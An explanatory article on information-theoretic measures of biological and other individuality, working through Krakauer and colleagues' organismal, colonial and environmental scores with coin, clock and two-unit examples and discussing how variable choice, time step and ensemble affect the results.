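# Information-theoretic measures of individuality across levels of organization

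## The idea that an individual carries information into its own future

An information-theoretic measure of individuality uses a record of how variables change over time to calculate how far a chosen group of them behaves as a unit. Such measures treat an individual as a collection of parts whose present state predicts its own future state. A cell, an ant colony or a company can qualify, because the definition does not require membranes, genes or offspring. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), written mainly by researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, gave the idea its best-known form.

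Biologists have practical reasons to want a definition of an individual. An ecologist has to decide which partners in a symbiosis to count separately, and an evolutionary biologist has to say what natural selection acts on. For most animals, it is obvious what counts as an individual. Godfrey-Smith observes in *Individuals* (2018) that prehistoric people would have found organisms easier to tell apart and count than almost anything else around them.

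### Cases that defeat the usual criteria

Biologists have turned this everyday judgement into several criteria. They have defined an individual as a thing that replicates, a thing whose immune system separates self from non-self, a set of metabolic reactions inside a membrane, or a unit of selection. Krakauer and colleagues test these criteria against organisms that fit them badly.

In many ant species, most workers never reproduce. If replication is the test, such a worker is not an individual, although it is plainly one animal. The paper adds that the colony as a whole does not replicate either. This is disputable, since colonies produce new colonies by sending out queens, but the paper's main point does not depend on it. A reproducing minority and a working majority together form something that persists and adapts, even though it consists of separate bodies with no common skin.

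The usual criteria for individuality do not settle where a virus's boundary lies. Its protein shell holds a largely inert genome, which encodes only a small fraction of the proteins needed to build the next virus. The host cell supplies the rest. As an active parasite, the virus therefore consists mostly of parts that the host's genes encode, yet it replicates, adapts and keeps an identity distinct from the host's. An observer could draw its boundary at the shell or around the whole working network inside the infected cell.

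Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016), in *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, estimate that a 70 kg "reference man" has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, though the bacteria weigh only about 0.2 kg in total. Neither the cell counts nor the weight is enough to decide whether the gut bacteria, which affect their host's development and survival, are part of the individual.

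Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, a 2020 report on the work, gives more examples. Slime-mould amoebas live separately and then mass into a tower to spread spores. In lichens, a fungus and an alga or bacterium function as one organism. The soft-bodied animals of the Ediacaran Period lived more than half a billion years ago, and palaeontologists still disagree about whether some of their fossils are single animals or colonies.

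### The proposal and its three commitments

Krakauer and colleagues define an individual as an aggregate that "propagates" information from its past into its future, and they count it as evidence of individuality when the amount is close to the maximum possible. They want to measure how a system holds together directly, and they regard a membrane as one way that some systems do so. They imagine visitors to an exoplanet who must pick out the individuals there from measurements alone, with almost no prior knowledge of life on that planet.

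The idea has roots in the early 1800s, when the French zoologist Georges Cuvier compared life to a vortex, which keeps its form while molecules constantly enter and leave it. If the matter is replaced, what lasts is a pattern, and information theory offers a way to measure how well it lasts.

The proposal involves three commitments about individuality. First, it is a matter of degree, so it makes more sense to ask how much individuality a virus has than whether it is an individual. Second, it can occur at any level of organization, from molecules to cultures, and no level, such as the cell or the organism, sets the standard for the others. Third, individuals can be nested, as an organelle is within a cell and a cell is within a body. What counts as environment therefore depends on the individual being considered. For a cell, it includes the rest of the body.

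Maxwell Ramstead, then at McGill University, told Quanta Magazine that he accepted the starting assumptions but thought the definition lacked a way to separate organisms from hurricanes. He argued that organisms maintain their own boundaries, and he was not sure that an organism could use these information measures to keep itself in existence. The 2020 paper acknowledges part of this problem by listing robustness, meaning some mechanism that corrects errors and keeps internal states steady, as a further requirement that would help to separate biological from merely physical persistence. However, none of its scores measures robustness. Someone looking for life needs this extra condition, but someone looking for units of any kind may be content to include hurricanes.

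A second worry is that prediction does not require copying. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (van der Wijngaart, 2024) points out that two physical quantities can be correlated without either being copied and used to produce anything. Van der Wijngaart's method looks for structures that replicate, vary and direct the making of other structures, and it tests the links by replaying a simulation with one input changed. This stricter standard suits heredity, but Krakauer and colleagues deliberately avoid it because they want to ask what individuality contributes to replication, which they could not do if replication were part of the definition of individuality.

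### Measuring prediction in bits

Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 supplies the units. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

The sum runs over the possible states s, and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

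I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S)

Here H(R | S) is the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows S. Suppose that half the coins in a large collection lie heads up, and that every minute someone turns each coin over with a probability of one in ten. An observer who has not looked at a coin has 1 bit of uncertainty about which face it will show in a minute. An observer who has seen its present face has 0.47 bits, so the present face provides 0.53 bits of information about the next one. It would provide the full bit if nobody touched the coins, and none if someone tossed them afresh every minute.

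A thing can persist unchanged and still have no mutual information with its own future. A two-headed coin is perfectly predictable, but its mutual information with its future is zero because there is no uncertainty to remove. A thing has to vary, over time or from one copy to another, before it can carry information into its future.

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between two variables when a third is known. For example, a second coin could lie beside the first and be tossed every minute, while the first is set each minute to heads if the two coins matched a minute earlier and tails if they differed. On its own, the first coin's present face doesn't help predict its next face, because the second coin is as likely to match it as not. For an observer who also sees the second coin, the first coin's present face determines its next face and so provides 1 bit of information.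 Information available only from two sources together is called synergistic.

The chain rule adds these quantities up. The information that two sources give jointly about R equals what one source gives alone plus what the other adds:

I(S₁, S₂; R) = I(S₁; R) + I(S₂; R | S₁)

With the matching rule the sum is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. Two untouched coins that someone laid on the table with the same face up also give a sum of 1 bit, because together they completely predict the first coin's next face. The total is the same in either order, but the whole bit is attributed to whichever coin is counted first, and the other adds nothing. Much of the later difficulty in measuring individuality comes from this dependence on order.

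### A system and its environment

To apply these quantities, Krakauer and colleagues divide the world into a system, which is the candidate individual, and an environment, which is everything else in the model. At time step n, the system is in state S_n and the environment is in state E_n, each drawn from a finite list. The states could be chemical concentrations, neuron firing rates or numbers of cells of different types, reduced to a manageable set of values.

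Two tables of probabilities drive the model. One, written φ, gives the chance of every possible next system state for each pair of present states. The other, ψ, does the same for the environment. A starting distribution picks the first pair of states, after which both parts update at the same moment from their joint state, and so on, step after step:

P(s′, e′ | s, e) = φ(e, s; s′) × ψ(s, e; e′)

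Information theorists call this kind of table a channel. Shannon had in mind something like a phone call, but the sender can also be a parent and the receiver its offspring. Here the sender is the system and its environment now, and the receiver is the system one time step later.

The product in the formula implies that, given the present pair of states, the next system state and the next environment state are independent. Real data can violate this, for example when an unmeasured factor influences both, or when the time step is long enough for the system and environment to affect each other within it. The model also assumes that the next states depend only on the present pair. The system taken alone may still seem to depend on its earlier states, because traces of them can survive in the environment and affect the system later.

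The system's state S_n and the environment's state E_n together give information about the system's next state, S_n+1, and the chain rule divides this information in two ways. The first starts with the information S_n gives on its own, which is the organismal score, and adds what E_n contributes once S_n is known, which is environmental determination. The second starts with the information E_n gives on its own and adds what S_n contributes once E_n is known, which is the colonial score. Krakauer told Quanta Magazine that an organismal measure would identify mammals and birds. The colonial kind might include an ant colony or a spider's web, and a tornado is an example of a form driven almost entirely by its surroundings.

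### From viruses to a general theory

The line of work began with viruses. Krakauer and Paolo Zanotto wrote the chapter "Viral Individuality and Limitations of the Life Concept", which later papers date to 2006, though it appeared in *Protocells*, edited by Rasmussen, Bedau and colleagues (2008). The 2020 paper credits the chapter with the term "autonomy" for the information that a system's present state gives about its next state, and takes the phrase "chimerical individuals" from Krakauer's work on viruses.

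A lecture on Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, explains the virus argument through an experiment by Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman grew a small RNA virus, Q-beta, in a test tube that always contained enzymes the virus would normally have to encode for itself. Over many rounds of replication, the viral genome shrank until it had completely lost the genes for those enzymes. The lecture concludes that an organism can leave information outside itself in a reliable environment, as humans do with vitamins, but has to carry the information along in an unreliable one. It extends the argument to the US Constitution, which persists only because people keep reading and applying it, and so depends on people much as people depend on vitamins.

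Meanwhile, Bertschinger and colleagues in Leipzig were working on the mathematics. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) describes their 2006 paper, which started from cognitive systems that reduce the flow of information from their surroundings by modelling them. A sealed box receives no information from outside, but only trivially, because nothing outside affects its future. In the non-trivial case, the environment does help to predict the system's future, but the system's own past already supplies the same prediction.

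In a Santa Fe working paper of the same year, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed the two quantities that later became the colonial and organismal scores. They argued that if a system cannot influence its environment, one should measure what its present state adds to predicting its future once the environment's history is known. If the system fully controls its environment, one should ignore the environment and use the mutual information between the system's present and future. Most real systems fall between these cases, and one cannot tell from the correlations whether the system or the environment caused them. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost published the work in a journal as *Autonomy* (2008), with a "causal" measure for cases in which the structure of the interaction is known. They tried their measure on simple automata, on an agent moving in space and on gliders, which are small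 travelling patterns in the Game of Life, a grid-based simulation.

The work described so far took the division between system and environment as given. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), a preprint of the later paper, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed an "algorithmic decomposition" meant to find that division from measurements. They compared their aim to Alan Turing's treatment of computation, which replaced several competing definitions with a procedure. Their own procedure was to enlarge the system one piece at a time and stop when this no longer improved the system's prediction of its own future.

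### What the 2020 paper leaves open

Krakauer and colleagues had a smaller ambition six years later, in 2020. They describe their scores as informational "windows" on individuality and state that they have no optimal algorithm for finding individuals. Their algebra shows that enlarging the system never lowers either individuality score, so the earlier procedure is incomplete. They also do not say how to choose the variables or the time scale, and they expect a future algorithm to settle those choices along with the boundary. Until then, an analyst has to choose the variables before computing the score that is supposed to justify them.

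The paper also contains no real data. Its one worked example has two units, a system and an environment, each with two possible states and a coupling strength set by hand. The example shows how the scores respond to known mechanisms, but not whether they would identify a colony, a virus or a person in measurements from nature. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers considered useful algorithms a long way off.

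*Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) also objects that the scores depend on which states happened to occur in the observed data. In the coin example, if an observer watched only tables where the coin started heads up, its first face would give zero bits about the next, even though the rule for turning it over was unchanged. The same paper notes that the 2020 paper used the split into unique, shared and synergistic information to interpret its scores but never calculated the separate parts. The most recent work on the idea, *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), follows lineages in cellular automata.

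For now, the analyst has to do most of the work. They must choose the variables, the time step and the set of runs or copies over which to take probabilities, and then propose a boundary between system and environment. They must estimate the probabilities from limited data, compute the scores, and intervene to check whether the system causes its own future or only correlates with it. They can then compare other boundaries and levels, and decide what counts as the same individual when its parts move, multiply or are replaced.

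## Choosing the variables, the time step and the ensemble

Before computing a score, an analyst has to decide what to measure and how finely, how far apart in time to take the readings, and which runs, times or copies to pool when estimating probabilities from frequencies (the ensemble). Any of these decisions can change a score from high to zero, even when the system under study stays the same. Krakauer and colleagues ask for consistent measurements "in an appropriate coordinate frame", such as concentrations, positions or firing rates, but they give no rule for telling which frames are appropriate.

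### The same world in different variables

A toy world has only two variables, x and y, each either +1 or −1. At every step, x takes a new random value, with +1 and −1 equally likely, while y keeps its old value with probability 0.881 and otherwise flips. This probability comes from the two-unit example in Krakauer and colleagues, with the system's coupling to its own past set to 1 and every other coupling set to zero.

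Suppose an analyst takes y as the system and x as the environment. If both values of y are equally common, an observer with no other information has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next y. Seeing the present y reduces this to 0.53 bits, so the organismal score A* is 0.47 bits. The other variable, x, scores zero.

A second analyst records x and the product xy, which is +1 when the two variables match and −1 when they differ. This record is as complete as the first, because multiplying x by xy gives y. But the next value of xy depends on the next value of x, which is a fresh coin toss, so xy is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the present state is. Both of the second analyst's variables therefore score zero. Their colonial scores and environmental determination are also zero, because the present state doesn't help predict the next value of either variable alone. Only the pair, treated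 as one system, still carries 0.47 bits.

The choice of variables is easy to overlook because most methods start after someone has made it. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, makes this point about Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes from statistics, which take a collection of variables as given. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may go on to reason from the wrong variables. Garrabrant also counts the alternatives. A world with four possible states has four "factorizations", or ways to label every state exactly once by a combination of variables. One uses a single four-valued variable, and the other three use a pair of two-valued ones:

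| Variables recorded | A* of the first | A* of the second | A* of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| y and xy | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| x and xy | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

The number of factorizations rises to 1,681 for eight states and 181,880,899,201 for sixteen. Four two-valued variables also make sixteen states, but an analyst who has settled on those variables has only 14 ways to assign some of them to the system and the rest to the environment. (Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, gives the general formula for n variables as 2ⁿ − 2.) The choice of variables therefore leaves far more room for error than the choice of boundary.

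In this small world, the second analyst could notice that something was wrong. Even given the whole present state, the next x and the next xy share 0.47 bits of information, because their product is the next y, which is partly predictable. The model of system and environment assumes that no such dependence remains, and neither of the other two pairs has it. This check doesn't help in a deterministic world, because the present state fixes everything that comes next and no dependence remains in any set of variables.

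How finely a variable is recorded also affects the score. Suppose a clock hand moves one place every hour around a dial with twelve places. If every hour is equally common in the data, the hand's position scores 3.58 bits. An analyst who records only whether the hour is odd or even gets 1 bit, because the two values alternate perfectly. An analyst who records only whether the hand is in the first or last six hours gets 0.35 bits, because the observer cannot tell from the half alone when the hand is about to cross into the other. Krakauer and colleagues compare such choices to looking in infrared, which reveals patterns that visible light does not show, but they accept that some filters will remove the signal entirely. Informational closure is one way to test a coarse-graining, but it also needs an initial set of variables.

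### The time step

In the two-variable world, y scores 0.47 bits when the analyst compares each reading with the next. At a lag of two steps the score is 0.26 bits, at five steps it is 0.05, and at ten it is 0.003. The probability that y has the same value after k steps is

½ (1 + 0.762ᵏ)

where 0.762 is the difference between the chance of keeping the value and the chance of flipping it. After five steps the probability is 0.63, which is not much better than a guess.

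The lag can change the ranking of candidates as well as their scores, because candidates lose information at different rates. For example, at lag 1 a system of two independent variables like y scores 0.95 bits, while a system with a single variable that keeps its value 98% of the time scores 0.86. At lag 5 the pair scores 0.10 bits and the single variable 0.56. An analyst looking for the strongest individual would therefore pick a different one depending on how often the instrument took a reading.

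Scores can also rise with the lag. Suppose that two random variables exchange values at every step. Neither predicts itself at lag 1, but each predicts itself perfectly at lag 2. Whether the two match never changes within a run, so their product scores 1 bit at every lag. The product is the variable worth recording here, whereas in the earlier example it hid the only thing that persisted. Preferring variables that look simple would therefore work in only one of the two cases.

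Krakauer and colleagues call the time scale "instrumentally critical" and expect the relevant regularities to be hard to observe at very short or very long scales. A high organismal score at the shortest available lag is also weak evidence of individuality, because almost anything that changes gradually is predictable from its own current state over a short enough interval. Even a puff of smoke is predictable in this way over a thousandth of a second.

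### Stones, clocks and the ensemble

Anything that never varies scores zero, like the two-headed coin. This seems to exclude stones, even though they are very persistent. Yet Jost (2020) says in *Biological information* that a stone does transmit information into the future by preserving its structure.

Specifying the ensemble resolves the disagreement. An observer who watches one stone for a year, and already knows its shape, learns nothing from seeing the same shape again. If the ensemble is instead all the stones on a beach, and they come in eight equally common shapes, an observer who picks a stone at random starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about the shape it will have next year. Looking at the stone today removes all of that uncertainty, so the stone scores 3 bits. Jost argues for the general principle that information is always relative to what the receiver already knows. The same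 choice between following one copy and comparing many arises for the weights of a language model, which stay fixed while it runs.

Clocks score even higher than stones. A deterministic clock with m equally common states has an entropy of log₂ m bits, and its present state determines the next, so it scores log₂ m bits. A clock that shows every second of the day has 86,400 states and scores 16.4 bits. This score also depends on the ensemble, because it comes from pooling readings taken at different times of day. If a laboratory starts a hundred such clocks at midnight and the analyst compares them all at one moment, they all show the same time, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the score is zero.

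Less extreme ensembles also change the result. If 90% of the copies of the two-variable world start with y at +1, the score of y at the first step falls from 0.47 to 0.19 bits, although the rule for flipping y is the same. Pooling different groups can also create a score. Suppose half the cells in a dish are permanently of one type and half of another. The type scores zero within either group but 1 bit across the whole dish. That bit reflects a lasting difference between cells, but it isn't evidence that any cell actively maintains its type.

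The organismal score is thus higher for regular variation, whether or not anything works to maintain it. Bourrat normalizes a causal version of the score by dividing it by the system's entropy, which gives the fraction of the system's uncertainty that its own past removes. Normalizing A* the same way gives every clock a score of 1, however finely someone reads it, and gives y a score of 0.47. A single unchanging stone has no score, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Bourrat points out that normalization can give a system with very few states as high a score as a much richer one. The suggested remedy is to normalize only above some minimum entropy, which the observer has to set.

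Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing, rather than prediction. They start with an ensemble of systems paired with environments, scramble the pairs, and run both the original and scrambled versions for a set time. They then compare how well the systems have kept their states within a narrow range, as measured by entropy.

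Swapping rocks between fields would hardly affect how many crumble within a year, and moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean would hardly change its condition an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if moved to another forest, where its memories of the hiding places are useless. Unlike the organismal score, the measure therefore separates birds from rocks and hurricanes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert state that their results still depend on the analyst's choice of time scale, starting distribution and division into system and environment. For humans, they suggest that a suitable time scale could lie anywhere from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.

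### Whether the individuals are really there

These examples raise a problem for anyone who wants to use the measures to discover individuals. In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues set out to "infer or detect" evolved individuals instead of assuming that they exist. Quanta Magazine describes Krakauer as looking for a more natural and objective way to identify biological units. If an analyst can stop the method from detecting an individual by multiplying two columns of data together, its objectivity is open to question.

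However, the same researchers often describe their measures as lenses or filters. Krakauer told Quanta Magazine that the aim was something like a microscope for seeing information move forward in time. He goes further in the Santa Fe Institute's (2020) news release, *What is an individual? Information Theory may provide the answer*, where he compares biology with quantum mechanics and treats natural selection as a kind of measurement that settles the preferred form of the individual. He adds, "What we find depends on what the observer is capable of seeing."

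A thing can be real even if we need a lens to see it, as bacteria were before the microscope. Once an analyst has stated the variables, the lag and the ensemble, the score is a fact that anyone can check. In the two-variable world, the pair as a whole has the same 0.47 bits in every complete set of variables, but how much of that information belongs to each part depends on the set. A measure of individuality has to determine how much belongs to each part in order to distinguish a system from its environment. The lens comparison is therefore a better argument that the measurements are real than that the boundaries are.

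Bourrat does not consider this a loss. On this reading, the theory makes no metaphysical commitments. A level is a level of description, and saying that a new individual has emerged means only that a certain coarse-graining now gives accurate predictions. This reading is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must give up hope of finding out whether colonies and viruses are individuals "in a deeper physical sense", in the words of the 2020 paper.

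Krakauer's appeal to natural selection is a more ambitious answer, since selection, rather than the scientist, would determine the variables. This might work for organisms, if selection acts on some groupings and not others. It would not help with a hurricane, and it is unclear what would play the same role for a company or a city, although the theory is meant to cover these as well.

The dependence on variables also makes a low score less informative than a high one. A high score shows that something in the chosen description persists, but a score of zero may mean only that the analyst recorded x and xy. Martin Biehl, who works on identifying agents in artificial systems, asked Quanta Magazine how people can be so confident that they are not missing "tons of hidden individuals". The recoding example shows that an analyst could easily miss them, even with complete and error-free data.

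### Whether the search can justify its own starting point

Krakauer and colleagues respond to the problem of choice by saying that the search for individuals should itself lend more support to some variables and time scales than to others. They do not say how this would work, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert outline a method for their own measure. They call the division into system and environment, the time scale and the starting distribution "subjective" choices of the scientist. They propose making these choices more objectively by picking the values that give the highest score on their measure, but leave the details to future work.

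Letting results guide the choice of variables is legitimate in principle. Scientists regularly choose between models by seeing which predicts best. The reasoning becomes circular when an analyst picks a description because it gives a high score and then cites that score as evidence that the description is the right one.

Choosing the variables, time step and ensemble that maximize the organismal score would also give poor answers, far from anything a biologist would want to know about individuals. For a variable like y, the score is always highest at the shortest lag. For a clock, it is highest for the finest description, so a 24-hour clock scores 16.4 bits when read to the second and only 4.58 when read to the hour. For a stone, it is highest when the ensemble is a beach with stones of as many different shapes as possible.

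The measure of Kolchinsky and Wolpert is less vulnerable to this. Over a very short time, scrambling a bird's surroundings makes no difference to its survival, so the shortest time scale does not automatically give the highest value. No choice of starting distribution can give a high value to a rock that weathers at the same rate everywhere. This suggests that a search can help to choose its own settings if the score is defined so that it falls when they become trivial, but the organismal score is not defined that way.

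Another way out of the circle is to judge the variables by standards that do not depend on the score. Philosophers of science have looked for such standards. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many methods of causal inference reach different conclusions about the same system depending on the variables, and assumes that some choices are better than others for causal analysis. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, summarizes Woodward's criteria as favouring variables that someone could in principle set independently of one another, that have unambiguous effects when set, and that figure in relationships that remain stable as background conditions change.

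*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, a variable whose effects are ambiguous. It combines types of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type increases. An Alignment Forum post, *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, generalizes this into the rule that a good variable has the same effect however one sets it at the more detailed level.

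In the two-variable world, this rule clearly favours y. Someone can flip xy by flipping x, which has no effect on the future, or by flipping y, which does, so the effect of setting xy is ambiguous, as it is with total cholesterol. Flipping y has the same effect on the future whether or not x also changes. The rule does not use y's score, so the high score is additional evidence for y. To use the rule, though, an analyst has to know the mechanism or be able to intervene, and someone with only a table of observations may be able to do neither.

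Rice doubts that criteria like Woodward's can settle the matter in general, because scientists build models for many purposes besides causal explanation. In practice, they choose from the variables that their instruments, data and mathematics make available, which Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". The variables they choose are the best of those available, but may not be the most natural. Rice allows for exceptions. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that a theorem in physics singles out certain variables, at a scale between atoms and bulk matter, as natural. Rice replies that many parts of science have no comparable result. Biology has none that would establish which measurements of an ant colony to record, so Rice's caution applies to any individual found in biological data.

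### Checks on the three choices

An analyst can find out how much a result owes to these choices by changing them one at a time.

A first check is to recode the variables without losing information, for example by replacing two measurements with their sum and difference. The score of all the variables together should stay the same, and if it changes, the calculation has a mistake. The scores of the parts may change, and a candidate that appears in only one of many reasonable codings is suspect. A second check is to move the cut-off points between categories, since the halved clock dial shows how much they can matter.

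Plotting each candidate's score against the time lag is more useful than computing the score at a single lag, because if the curves cross, the ranking of candidates depends on the sampling rate. It helps to fix the range of lags beforehand from an independently known timescale, such as how long a cell takes to divide or how quickly a colony replaces its workers.

The analyst can test the ensemble by following one copy over time, comparing many copies at one moment, and repeating the calculation within each subgroup. If the score appears only in the pooled data, it reflects fixed differences between copies. If it vanishes when all the copies start at the same point in their cycle, as the clock's does, it depends on not knowing where each copy is in that cycle.

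A published result should list all the settings the analyst tried, including those where the score was zero, and state which findings held across them. In the two-variable world, the figure of 0.47 bits changes with both the lag and the starting distribution, but y predicts itself better than x or xy at every lag and in every ensemble where y varies.

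## Computing the scores and reading them

Once an analyst has fixed the variables, the time step and the ensemble, all the scores come from one quantity. This is I(S_n, E_n; S_n+1), the information that the present states of the system and the environment together give about the system's next state. The chain rule divides this total in two ways:

total = A* + nC, where A* = I(S_n+1; S_n) and nC = I(S_n+1; E_n | S_n)

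total = I(S_n+1; E_n) + A, where A = I(S_n+1; S_n | E_n)

Here A* is the organismal score, nC is environmental determination and A is the colonial score. A* includes everything the system's present state predicts, even if the environment also predicts it, whereas A includes only what the system's state adds to the environment's prediction. Krakauer and colleagues do not name the remaining term, I(S_n+1; E_n), which Bourrat calls "environmental influence".

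Krakauer and colleagues match each of the three scores to a kind of individual. They expect a high A* to identify organisms, which have evolved or learned to share a lot of information with their environment and also hold private information they need to function. They expect a high A to identify colonial individuals, such as microbes, which share little information with their environment and adapt through continual regulation. They associate nC with forms that the environment imposes, such as the vortices that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid.

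Each score is a difference between two entropies:

A* = H(S_n+1) − H(S_n+1 | S_n)

A = H(S_n+1 | E_n) − H(S_n+1 | S_n, E_n)

nC = H(S_n+1 | S_n) − H(S_n+1 | S_n, E_n)

An analyst needs only four numbers to compute the scores: an observer's uncertainty about the system's next state after seeing neither the system nor the environment, only the system, only the environment, or both.

### Four settings of a two-unit model

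The two-unit model of Krakauer and colleagues is simple enough to work through by hand. Each unit takes the value +1 or −1. If the present values of the system and the environment are s and e, the system's next value is +1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2h)), where h = αs + βe + γse

Alpha couples the system to its own present value and beta couples it to the environment's. Gamma couples it to the product of the two, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The environment follows the same kind of rule with its own couplings. The full formula also has a constant that favours one of the two values, but this constant is zero in everything that follows. The next value is +1 with probability 0.881 when h is 1, 0.5 when h is 0, and 0.119 when h is −1.

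Four settings show what affects each score. Any coupling not mentioned is zero, and an environment with no couplings is a fresh coin toss at every step.

- **Own memory** (alpha = 1, random environment). The system keeps its value with probability 0.881. This is the variable y of the earlier two-variable world.
- **Random driver** (beta = 1, random environment). The system takes on the environment's present value with probability 0.881, whatever its own value is.
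- **Stay-or-switch signal** (gamma = 1, random environment). The system probably keeps its value if the environment is at +1, and probably reverses it if the environment is at −1.
- **Persistent driver** (beta = 1, and the environment has a coupling of 2 to itself). The system takes on the environment's value as before, but the environment now keeps its own value with probability 0.982.

In every setting, an observer who sees both units can predict the system's next value with a probability of 0.881. The uncertainty that remains is

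−0.881 log₂ 0.881 − 0.119 log₂ 0.119 = 0.161 + 0.366 = 0.527 bits

Since both values are equally common, an observer who sees nothing has 1 bit of uncertainty. The total information is therefore 0.473 bits in all four settings, and only its division changes:

| Setting | Uncertainty seeing nothing | Seeing the system | Seeing the environment | Seeing both | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
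| Own memory | 1 | 0.527 | 1 | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0 |
| Random driver | 1 | 1 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0 | 0 | 0.473 |
| Stay-or-switch signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.527 | 0 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| Persistent driver | 1 | 0.761 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.239 | 0 | 0.234 |

Only the figure of 0.761 takes more than one step to work out. Under the persistent driver, the system's present value probably matches the environment's previous value, which in turn probably matches its present one. The system and the environment therefore match now with probability

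0.881 × 0.982 + 0.119 × 0.018 = 0.867

The system's next value matches the environment's present value with probability 0.881, so it matches the system's own present value with probability

0.867 × 0.881 + 0.133 × 0.119 = 0.780

A coin that lands one way 78% of the time has an entropy of 0.761 bits, so the organismal score is 1 − 0.761 = 0.239 bits. nC is the remaining 0.234 bits.

The own-memory setting gives equal organismal and colonial scores, so they cannot show whether the unit is more like an organism or a colony. Under the stay-or-switch signal, the system's present value strongly affects its next value, but only an observer who also sees the environment can detect this. An analyst who computed only A* would find no dependence. A and nC each count the same 0.473 bits in this setting, so adding them would count those bits twice.

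The persistent driver has the opposite effect on A*. The system has no memory, but its present value gives information about the environment's present value, which determines what comes next. Krakauer and colleagues write that A* should be high when a system largely controls its environment. Here A* is half of the total although the system controls nothing, a simple case of confounding. The colonial score is zero, as it should be for a system that adds nothing of its own.

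### What the parameter sweeps found

Krakauer and colleagues vary the system's three couplings together, once with the random environment and once with the persistent one. Without gamma, they find both kinds of individual most readily when alpha and beta are high, and report that the two become indistinguishable there. However, in a random environment, adding beta = 1 to the own-memory setting lowers A* from 0.473 to 0.175 bits and A to 0.260 bits. Unless alpha is clearly stronger, a strong beta lowers both scores substantially.

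In the persistent environment, they find high A* with low A and low nC when beta is far from zero and gamma is low. They interpret this as adaptation, in which the system has internalized information that used to flow in from outside. The model's formula gives the same pattern: raising beta from 1 to 3 increases A* from 0.239 to 0.843 bits and reduces nC from 0.234 to 0.132. "Adaptation" overstates this result, because the system has only become a more faithful copy of a slowly changing environment.

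As gamma rises, the organismal and colonial scores diverge. Colonial individuals become clearest at low alpha and beta, organismal individuals remain only at high alpha, and nC becomes almost indistinguishable from A. In the stay-or-switch setting, A and nC are exactly equal. Total information is lowest at low alpha and beta when gamma is 0, but highest there when gamma is 5.

According to the paper, gamma also reduces the system's entropy. In a random environment, this happens only if alpha and beta are also in effect, because gamma alone leaves the system at +1 half the time, which gives it a full bit of entropy.

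### Unique, shared and synergistic information

The scores overlap because each mixes different kinds of information. Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 in an attempt to separate these kinds. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is useful alone, and the information is synergistic. If both letters contain the same plain message, the information is shared.

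For a system and its environment, the method divides the information about the system's next state into four parts:

- **Unique to the system**: available from the system's present state and not from the environment's. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to memory.
- **Unique to the environment**: available only from the environment. They regard this as information flow in the narrow sense.
- **Shared**: available from either one alone. They suggest adaptive information as an example.
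- **Synergistic**: available only from both together. They compare it to regulation.

The parts have to add up to the ordinary quantities. *Shannon observables* (2025) states the general rule, which is that the information from any group of sources equals the sum of all the parts accessible from that group. With two sources, this gives

A* = shared + unique to the system

A = synergistic + unique to the system

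nC = synergistic + unique to the environment

I(S_n+1; E_n) = shared + unique to the environment

In the four settings, these equations determine every part, provided that none can be negative. In the own-memory setting, for example, the environment alone predicts nothing, so the shared part and the part unique to the environment are both zero. All of A* is then unique to the system, and since A equals A*, the synergy is zero.

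| Setting | Unique to the system | Unique to the environment | Shared | Synergistic | Shared minus synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory | 0.473 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random driver | 0 | 0.473 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay-or-switch signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.473 | −0.473 |
| Persistent driver | 0 | 0.234 | 0.239 | 0 | 0.239 |

The last column is a fourth score, which Krakauer and colleagues call environmental coding. They abbreviate it as NTIC, after the older idea of non-trivial informational closure. It seems to require a decomposition, since they define it as shared minus synergistic information. But A* and A both contain the part unique to the system, which disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

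A* − A = (shared + unique to the system) − (synergistic + unique to the system) = NTIC

*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) gives the same identity for any three variables. The difference is co-information, an old quantity that neuroscientists have often used to measure synergy. An analyst can therefore compute all four scores from the same four entropies without deciding how to measure shared or unique information.

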